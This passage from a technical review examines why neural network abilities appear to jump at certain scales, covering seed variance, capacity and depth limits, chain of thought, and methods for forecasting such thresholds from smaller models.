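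They also divided the text into blocks of 21 words and calculated the variance of the number of correct words per block, divided by the mean. This ratio started near 1 and ended well below it, while the ratio for wrong words did the opposite. They interpret the swap as a sign of reorganisation, but simple arithmetic predicts it. If each word is independently correct with probability $q$, the ratio is $1-q$ for correct words and $q$ for wrong ones. The two ratios will then swap as the network gets more words right, however gradually it improves. (This doesn't explain a brief wobble in the ratios around step 250.)

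The measures also share a weakness with exact-match scores, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. All of them, including those the paper calls internal, describe the text that the network writes rather than its weights, so they are weak evidence that anything inside the network changed abruptly.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did use the weights. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded the loss on each of 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. They then grouped digits whose loss had fallen at similar times. The groups largely matched the position of the digit, such as tens or hundreds, but digits that need a 1 carried over made up at most 51% of any group.

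Their explanation is that the loss on a single digit can depend on several skills learned at different times. (The quantization model runs into the same difficulty with single tokens.) They therefore divided each change in loss among different directions in which the weights could move. If the weights go from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the part of the change on example $x$ that comes from direction $b$ is approximately

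$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is how sensitive the loss is to movement in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved. The researchers added a correction for curvature. They chose up to 50 directions along which the loss curved strongly and regrouped the digits for each one.

This time, 97% of one group were digits with a carry. In 35.5% of the groups, the curve bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. The researchers call these bends hidden breakthroughs, and found none in the undivided losses. In a network with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups that shared a grammatical pattern, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

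The 35.5% figure probably overstates how often learning is abrupt, because every curve has a point where it bends most and the definition sets no minimum for how sharp the bend must be. The 97% is also the best result from many more groups than the 51%, so chance could have raised it more. But one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries, so the method seems to separate carrying from the rest of addition. The results support the idea that a smooth loss can hide skills learned at different times, but they are less convincing as evidence that the network learns each skill suddenly.

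### Why identical networks can end up with different scores

Two networks with the same design and data can still differ in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Zhao and colleagues found that the seed made little difference to overall training loss. The distribution of losses across 80 runs had a single smooth peak. On some tasks, however, the scores fell into two separate groups.

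In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. All the smallest networks failed. At many of the larger sizes, some runs scored near zero and others did well, with few in between. As the networks grew, a larger share of runs succeeded and the average score mostly rose gradually. But the most common score jumped when successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

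Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that the chance of success rises evenly over five model sizes. The table shows two series of scores that a developer might get from training one model of each size, and the average score over many runs at each size.

| Model size | Chance of success | One series of single runs | Another series | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
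| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 0% | 63% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

With these odds, 57% of such series would show a single jump from failure to success, though not always at the same size. In another 41%, at least one model would fail after a smaller one had succeeded. Using the same seed for every size doesn't help, because networks of different sizes would still get unrelated starting weights.

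The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes smoothly, so exact-match scoring did not create them. They also found separate groups in the loss on MMLU questions when they retrained copies of Qwen2.5. This limits the mirage argument, since a run can land in either group whichever score one uses.

Chance can also make larger networks look worse. On a counting task, the average score fell and then rose again as the networks got wider, although the successful runs kept improving. The average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Wu and Lo attribute U-shaped curves to the difficulty of the questions, but changes in the odds that a run succeeds could also produce them.

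But averaging over runs doesn't always remove a jump. In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right rule moves the main verb "does" to the front, while a simpler rule wrongly moves "doesn't" because it comes first. The researchers varied the share of training sentences whose structure favours the right rule. When this share reached 10%, the average score over 80 runs jumped from near 0% to 80%. At 90%, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, as if they had no consistent rule. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks followed a rule more consistently, but it was sometimes the wrong one.

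Differences in timing might account for some of the failures. In the parity experiments, the starting weights largely determined how long a network took to learn. If researchers stop every run after the same number of steps, some networks will have improved suddenly and others won't have yet, so the scores will form two groups. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition networks for at most 30,000 steps, which was enough for the networks to master numbers of the lengths used in training. But grokking can happen long after a network has fitted its training data, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more time.

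The effect of chance is harder to judge in large language models. The addition networks were tested on longer numbers than any they had trained on, and results outside the training range often vary more between runs. Each run in the Qwen2.5 experiment started from the same trained model with a few parts reset, so the experiment doesn't show how much complete training runs would differ. OpenAI published results for only one GPT-3 model of each size. The 13-billion-parameter model got some sums right and others wrong, which looks more like partial ability than an unlucky run that learned nothing, but measuring how much chance affected its score would require another run at that size.

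## Minimum size: when a network is too small or too shallow for a task

Some failures would remain even with a luckier run or longer training. A network may have too few parameters to store the facts a task needs, or too few layers to carry out the steps.

### Storage as a budget

In Michaud and colleagues' theory, networks learn the most frequent skills first, so scores rise gradually on a test that mixes common and rare skills. Scores should rise abruptly on a test of many equally frequent facts, because the facts all become worth learning at about the same network size. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, worked this out for networks trained mainly on web text, with a smaller share of fact-dense text.

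They treat storage capacity as a budget. Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so an ideal learner would use each unit of capacity where it lowers that loss most. For web text, the first units capture common patterns and lower the loss a lot, while later units lower it less and less. For the facts, every unit lowers the loss by the same small amount until the network has stored them all.

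Suppose that the $m$-th unit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by $100/m^2$, that each unit used for facts lowers it by 0.01, and that the facts take up 50 units in total. The first 100 units are then best used for web text, the next 50 for facts, and any after that for web text again.

| Capacity | Used for web text | Used for facts | Share of facts stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
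| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 110 | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 125 | 100 | 25 | 50% |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 100% |

The network with 50 units has room for every fact but stores none, because using its units to model web text lowers the loss more. Capacity needs to grow only 1.5-fold for a network to go from storing no facts to storing all of them. If each fact came up twice as often, a unit used for facts would lower the loss by about 0.02, and networks would start storing facts at 71 units.

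In general, if the loss on web text falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, and each fact has frequency $f$ in the whole mixture, the rise starts at a capacity of roughly

$$M \propto \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}.$$

The example has $\alpha = 1$. Gu and colleagues prove that the best possible learner with limited capacity would store nothing if it were below one size and everything if it were above a second, larger size. Real training might not find the best allocation, so they also ran experiments.

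### Biographies mixed with web text

One study trained networks with 14 to 410 million parameters on web text mixed with 320,000 generated biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. The networks had to complete sentences about these people with exactly the right words. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain network size, then climbed quickly to over 60%. This happened at a smaller size when biographies made up a larger share of the text.

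They also kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the share of biographies:

| Share of biographies in the text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% (same as guessing) |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The rise is steep, but it passes through intermediate values. The loss showed similar transitions, so exact-match scoring does not explain them.

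Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter network's accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers trained it 16 times as long, so that it saw each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy also stayed near zero for a 410-million-parameter network trained four times as long on a larger set of biographies.

The theory also predicts that a network can learn more facts when its training text contains fewer of them. When 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter network did no better than guessing. When only 720,000 of those biographies filled the same 20%, each one appeared more often, and the network recalled 40% of the facts. With 800,000, it recalled only 1.2%. This is strong evidence that the frequency of each fact matters, although the exact number of biographies at which recall drops may differ in another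 run.

In a further test, some biographies were much more common than others. The lowest frequency at which a network reliably learned a biography fell as a power law in the network's size, with an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted by the theory. With the measured exponent, a network ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

A similar relation held for published models answering questions about real people and things, with Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact occurs. But the relation is so loose that when Gu and colleagues used it to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

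They found the same kind of threshold when networks learned to calculate the slope between two points, so it is not limited to memorised facts. But they acknowledge that real sources such as Wikipedia mix facts that vary in how often they appear and how hard they are to learn. Each fact may have its own threshold while the score on a broad knowledge test rises smoothly.

### How many steps fit into one pass

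Each layer of a transformer can combine information from many tokens at once, but it needs the results of the layer below. A single pass through the network can therefore do a lot of work in parallel but only a short series of steps that depend on each other, as *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies this limit with a task that repeatedly applies the lookup an induction head performs. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop starts at the final "a", goes back to the previous "a" and moves one letter right, to "b". The second hop starts at that "b", goes back to the previous "b" and moves one letter right, to "c".

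The obvious method takes one layer per hop, but a network can go faster by doubling the number of hops with each layer. First, it finds the one-hop destination of every letter in the string at the same time. The next layer looks up the destination of each destination, which is two hops from the original letter. Another layer gives four hops, and another eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, so six are enough for 16 hops.

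It is harder to prove that a network with fewer layers must fail. Sanford and colleagues prove this for networks that are narrow relative to the number of hops, but only by assuming a well-known conjecture that parallel machines with limited memory need many rounds of messages to tell one large ring of connected points from two rings each half its size.

For a single layer, there is a proof that needs no conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers two lookups in a row among $n$ items, such as finding a person's teacher and then that teacher's employer. A layer with $H$ attention heads, $d$ numbers to represent each token and $p$ bits per number cannot always get this right if

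$$H(d+1)p < n\log n.$$

For a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, the left side is 12,480, so the layer is too small for 1,250 items (taking the logarithm to base 2). This is a strict minimum size because no amount of training could overcome it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, ask how long an input a network of a given depth can handle. One of their tasks is state tracking, such as following five objects through a series of $n$ rearrangements. They prove that $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough. A 32-layer network could therefore follow 64 rearrangements, and an 80-layer network over 260,000. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000, but those figures leave out the rounding up in the formula.)

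Their other task is to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. For a graph with 128 points, 32 layers are enough, but the method needs about 2 million blank tokens as working space.

If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, no network of fixed depth can do either task on inputs of every length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all known results put transformers without written steps in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Extra width is a poor substitute for depth, because under the same conjectures the width would have to grow faster than any power of the input length.

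### What training finds

These proofs show that a deep enough network has suitable weights, but training may not find them. On the string task, training largely succeeded. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, and the networks' attention patterns resembled the doubling method. A developer who went from five layers to six would therefore see a jump in the score on a 16-hop test.

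Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks to track rearrangements of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which each network reached 95% accuracy. Doubling the sequence length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their proof. In networks with six layers, doubling the width added only about 7 rearrangements to the longest sequence. Extrapolating these fits to 64 rearrangements gives 13 layers at a width of 512, or a width of about 26,000 with six layers. The fits are based on the best of several runs for each setting, so a typical run may need more layers.

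Facts stored in the weights are harder to combine. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on facts about 500 invented people. They asked it questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The network had seen every individual fact, but not the test questions, and had to answer immediately.

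| Facts to combine | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% |

The same network succeeded when given twice as much data, so its earlier failure did not show that it was too small. The main difficulty was the number of ways to combine relations. When the researchers allowed only one choice for each of the first two relations, the network learned to combine four facts from just 20,000 questions. Starting with easier questions also reduced the data needed, but did not remove the problem.

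Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the number of facts, rather than with its logarithm. The intermediate people appeared one after another in successive layers. The two results are compatible, probably because the tasks provide different information. In the string task, all the links are in the text, so the network can follow many at once. A question about Jennifer names only her, so the network has to find her instructor before it can look up the next fact.

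### Writing out the steps

A network can avoid the depth limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from that result. In the string task, it could write "b" and then "c", and each pass would need only enough layers for one hop.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a network of fixed depth that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can carry out any calculation that takes $T$ logic gates, provided the list of numbers representing each token grows slightly with the length of the text. They also trained networks on three tasks that seem to require many steps in sequence, including repeated squaring. Even shallow networks succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps, while networks that answered directly needed many layers or failed altogether.

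Written steps can also reduce the width a network needs. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives designs for one-layer networks that combine $k$ facts drawn from $R$ kinds of relation. In one design without written steps, the number of values representing each token grows as $R^k$, while with written steps it grows roughly as $R$. For 10 kinds of relation and 4 facts, these factors are 10,000 and 10. These figures apply to particular designs, and a better design without written steps might need less width.

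The number of steps a network writes out affects what it can compute. A six-layer network can do 16 hops in a single pass, but Sanford and colleagues prove that a narrow one-layer network has to write at least 16 tokens to do the same. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a network stays in TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough for state tracking.

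The content of the steps matters too. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Fan and Xiao (2026) trained small networks on a similar state-tracking task. Networks that learned to write out their steps solved inputs of every length tested, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased the steps. Fan and Xiao also prove that replacing the steps with meaningless filler tokens cannot preserve the benefit. So the gain comes from the recorded results, not just from the extra computation of writing more tokens.

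A size threshold can therefore disappear when a model reasons at length. This may partly explain why GPT-5 multiplied far more accurately when it reasoned for longer, and why even very small models got better at long additions after they were trained to write down intermediate results.

A network that writes out intermediate steps still has to get each step right, and writing more does not help it recall a fact it never stored. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting helped only the larger models, so a size threshold remained.

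### Reinforcement learning with up to 1,024 layers

Most networks that control simulated robots from measurements such as joint positions have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, gives the agent a goal but no demonstrations or hand-designed rewards for partial progress. A critic learns which actions tend to lead to which later situations, and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates as likely to reach the goal.

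The experiments covered ten tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, reaching a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

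Scores often jumped at a particular depth, which differed between tasks. The jump came at 8 layers in the ant's big maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, a 64-layer agent still struggled and collapsed by the wall, while 256-layer agents learned to vault over it or to sit on it and wriggle across. Scores in that maze improved further at 1,024 layers.

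Parameter count does not explain these gains. A network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048 units on all three tasks where the researchers compared depth with width, even though the wider network had far more parameters.

The depth at which performance jumps may not be the minimum the task requires, though, because these agents collect their own training data. A slightly better agent explores further, gets more useful experience and improves again, which could turn a small advantage into a large one. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data that a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped the networks learn from good data but did not make up for poor exploration.

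A comparison with SAC, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, is stronger evidence against a strict minimum. In both humanoid mazes, SAC with a shallow network of ordinary size did at least as well as the 64-layer agents. The jumps therefore depend on the learning method as well as the depth.

Depth also helped mostly in contrastive reinforcement learning with fresh data. SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, gained nothing from more than 4 layers. When contrastive agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers made performance much worse in two of three environments and slightly better in the third.

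The researchers mostly doubled the depth at each step, so they could locate a jump only to within a factor of two. Training became unstable at the largest size, so they used 1,024 layers in the critic but only 512 in the actor. Training that system for the U-shaped maze took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for the 4-layer version.

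## Whether a threshold can be foreseen from smaller models

Wei and colleagues claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. A steep curve alone doesn't support this claim, because a forecaster can predict even a very steep rise if they know where it begins. But that point is hard to find while every existing model still scores at the floor.

### Scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained over 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of the models on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, testing snapshots during training, and the other 28 on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

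On all 12 tasks tested, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On eight tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation. The shared threshold is less remarkable because the two exams are much alike and the two mathematics tasks contain the same problems.

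The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four tasks are harder.

They also rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The average probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, here the sum of squared errors over the four options, improved earlier, but it got no better than 0.75. Giving each option 25% scores 0.75 without any knowledge of the subject, so the early improvement may only mean that the models became less confident in their guesses. Du and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the mathematics problems, where exact-match scoring could still hide early progress.

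A loss threshold implies a threshold in size. If the amount of data is fixed and loss follows $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^\alpha$, a task with threshold $\eta$ needs at least

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. Researchers can forecast the loss of a larger model quite well, so the remaining problem is to find $\eta$. Du and colleagues found it by training models that passed it.

Even a known loss threshold gives only a rough forecast of the scale needed to reach it. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, with 20 training tokens per parameter, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times the compute, so an error of 0.05 in the threshold would change the predicted compute by a factor of more than two. The threshold of 2.2 also cannot be applied to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens.

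Models with equal loss may also differ in ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on other tasks. Du and colleagues argue that the 2023 work's theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, which large language models are not.

### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

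In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to estimate the threshold before any model passes it. They found that when models are fine-tuned on examples of a task, their performance starts to rise at a higher loss, which means earlier in training or at a smaller size. With more examples, the rise starts at a still higher loss. One can therefore estimate the threshold by measuring where the rise begins for several amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolating to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

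They model the score as

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\ 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where $L$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The other letters are constants that they fit to the results.

They tested the method on snapshots of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula only to the 3-billion model, which scored at or very near the floor throughout, and checked the forecast against the two larger ones. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the real one. They then removed the best snapshots to see how early a forecast could still succeed. The lead in training compute was 4.3-fold for MMLU and 3.9-fold for GSM8K. It was only 2.3-fold for CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical,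 and 1.9-fold for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

A tolerance of 0.1 is generous because, as the Chinchilla example shows, it can correspond to a larger factor of compute than the lead itself. Always guessing a loss slightly below that of the best current model would therefore often count as a success. The test is still informative, because some forecasts from earlier snapshots missed by more than 0.1. The chosen form of $E(D)$ also generally did best among several alternatives on these same four tasks, so it might do less well on new ones.

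In another test, the method correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would begin to score above chance on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. Developers could use the method to compare training data without training large models.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast for a task that every model in a family still failed. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, Meta's Llama 2 solved 0.04% of the problems with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.16% with 70 billion. They predicted that performance would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability that the network already has.

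### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Fine-tuning many snapshots takes a lot of work and requires access to the model's weights. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used published models instead. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks and looked for a few weighted averages that accounted for most of the differences between models. The first average, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

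Within each family, general ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given level. To predict the score $y$ on some other task, as a fraction between 0 and 1, Ruan and colleagues used

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} \approx \beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3 + \alpha,$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are a model's values on the three factors. This gives an S-curve like the one used earlier to define midpoint and width.

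They tried it on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to models with less compute and predicted the scores of those with more. The forecasts were often accurate even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, and they were much better than forecasts from compute alone. With so many models close together, the scores also seemed to rise in smooth S-curves. This supports the suspicion that some jumps in the original survey look abrupt because of the gaps between model sizes.

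Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up well. This is better evidence than a test on models that existed when the formulas were published, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the newer models' results.

But the forecasts included results from weaker models that already scored above the floor. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of these models had near-perfect scores that the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value to make the test harder. The method also requires a new model's scores on the common benchmarks. The researchers used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps), but the inputs also included GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests.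 To forecast the performance of a model that nobody has trained yet, one would first have to forecast its factors from compute, which adds another source of error.

### Predicting the loss on the right answer first

A third method forecasts accuracy in two steps. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a model's loss on the text of the right answers, using the same formula in $N$ and $D$ that Hoffmann and colleagues used for ordinary text. They then use an S-curve to convert this task loss into accuracy.

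They fitted both steps to 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2. Training the small models took about 1% of the compute used to train the two large ones. On four of eight tasks, including MMLU, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error over all eight tasks was about 4 points, compared with over 30 points when they predicted accuracy from $N$ and $D$ in one step.

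The errors were largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 17% of the actual score. Using the loss on ordinary web text as the intermediate step reduced this to 1.4%, but worsened the forecast for HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. A forecaster would have to choose between the two intermediate steps before seeing the result. Errors tended to be larger on tasks where the loss fluctuated a lot between the last few snapshots of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, so such noise is a useful warning sign. The researchers had already left out two tasks because of this noise, so the average error is probably lower than it would be on an unselected set.

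Question format matters most for thresholds. Bhagia and colleagues give the model one answer at a time and pick the one with the lowest loss. In the more common format, the prompt lists all the options and the model has to reply with a letter. They report that models can't do this at all until they reach several billion parameters, and they leave forecasts for that format largely to future work. Their MMLU forecasts therefore succeed partly because they use a version of the exam without the threshold that makes the usual version hard to predict.

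### Probability on the wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how performance becomes harder to predict as the measure moves from loss to accuracy. They tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely the score on each question rose with training compute.

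The first measure was the probability a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. On ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. The second measure divided this probability by the total for all the listed options, as many tests do, and the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed the share little, and converting it to right or wrong reduced it further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

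However, a larger model often assigns a higher probability to all the options. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 2%, while that of each of three wrong answers rises from 1% to 3%. The right answer's share of the four options' total probability then falls from 25% to 18%. Accuracy also depends on how the remaining share is divided among the wrong answers. A right answer with a 40% share ranks first if the three others have 20% each, but not if one of them has 60%. These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first.

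Part of the last drop is a mathematical effect of scoring answers as simply right or wrong. If a large family of models gets a question wrong up to some amount of compute and right from then on, the rank correlation can't exceed about 0.87, and it exceeds 0.75 only if the change comes in the middle half of the models. Even perfectly orderly progress would therefore often fail this test. But this doesn't explain the larger drop, from 90% to 40%, which comes while the scores are still continuous.

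Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had earlier removed jumps in LaMDA's scores by switching to the Brier score. In this later paper, they and their co-authors find that the Brier score does not restore predictability, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on each question. It is unclear whether this would work, because for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, an intermediate loss that takes wrong answers into account. It improved some forecasts, but on MMLU the relative error rose from about 1% to about 20%.

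### How many tasks scale smoothly

Most of these studies chose a few tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that performance scales reliably. Scores followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend or improved abruptly.

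The 61% covers all five of these patterns, and only one of them is a breakthrough, so it does not measure how common thresholds are. The breakthrough tasks are those that an S-curve fits better than a straight line, and an S-curve can also be predictable with enough models on both sides of the rise. Some tasks with no trend might show one across a wider range of models. In a second set of models, Lourie and colleagues found no trend in scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, because the models' losses were too close together. A trend appeared over the wider range of loss in the Gadre data.

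Small changes in method also altered the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences. On HellaSwag, models trained on two collections of web text fell on the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text, but on separate curves when they measured it on program code. A loss threshold may therefore hold for models trained on one collection but not for those trained on another.

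Researchers in 2026 still treat the problem as open. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the 39% figure and concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) says forecasts of task scores are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. But it also cites work from 2025 in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions, so some of the irregularity may come from differences in how researchers train and test models.

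*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of fitting a single formula, to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the loss. This is a clear improvement, but a low average error doesn't rule out a missed jump, because failing to predict a 60-point rise on one task would increase the average by only 0.9 points.

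### Predictable in hindsight, in distribution and in advance

A threshold is predictable in hindsight if, once models have passed it, its position can be worked out from some other quantity. Du and colleagues showed that this holds for four tasks and one mixture of training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance".

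Predictability in distribution means being able to forecast an average or a proportion without knowing the individual results. Some cases provide good evidence for it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI used models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its average performance on a set of short programming problems, although results on single problems sometimes got worse with scale. In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, someone with many runs at each size could have forecast the odds of success for a slightly larger network, but not the result of any single run.

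Predicting a threshold in advance means saying where the rise will begin while all the available models still score at the floor. OpenAI's forecast doesn't qualify, because its smaller models could already solve some of the problems. PassUntil can measure progress close to the floor, but its forecasts covered only a 1.6-fold increase in size. Snell and colleagues came closest. They forecast thresholds using models trained with a quarter to half of the compute needed to reach them, but on tasks that larger models were already known to pass. Their forecast for APPS, the only one for a task that every model in the family still failed, has not been checked.

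## Stylised problems on which a simple method is provably optimal

The thresholds described so far concern tasks that small networks fail. On some other problems, a rule with one adjustable number is provably optimal. Such a proof applies only to a fully specified problem, which means defining what can happen and how likely it is, what the agent can observe and do, and how to score the outcome. If any of this changes, the rule may no longer be the best, and the proof doesn't show how much worse it has become.

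Which method is optimal also depends on the score. An agent that maximises its average reward values a 50% chance of 100 points the same as a certain 50. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that people are more cautious than this, which can be an advantage when safety is at stake, and trains agents that also take risk into account. Those agents will sometimes choose differently from one that maximises the average, although neither is making a mistake by its own score.

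### The linear-quadratic regulator

In the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control theory, an agent has to keep a system close to a target despite random disturbances. In the simplest version, $x$ is the distance from the target and $u$ is the agent's correction. The next distance is $x + u$ plus noise that averages zero and doesn't depend on the past. Each step carries a penalty of $x^2 + u^2$, which penalises both large errors and large corrections. The agent's objective is to minimise the long-run average penalty.

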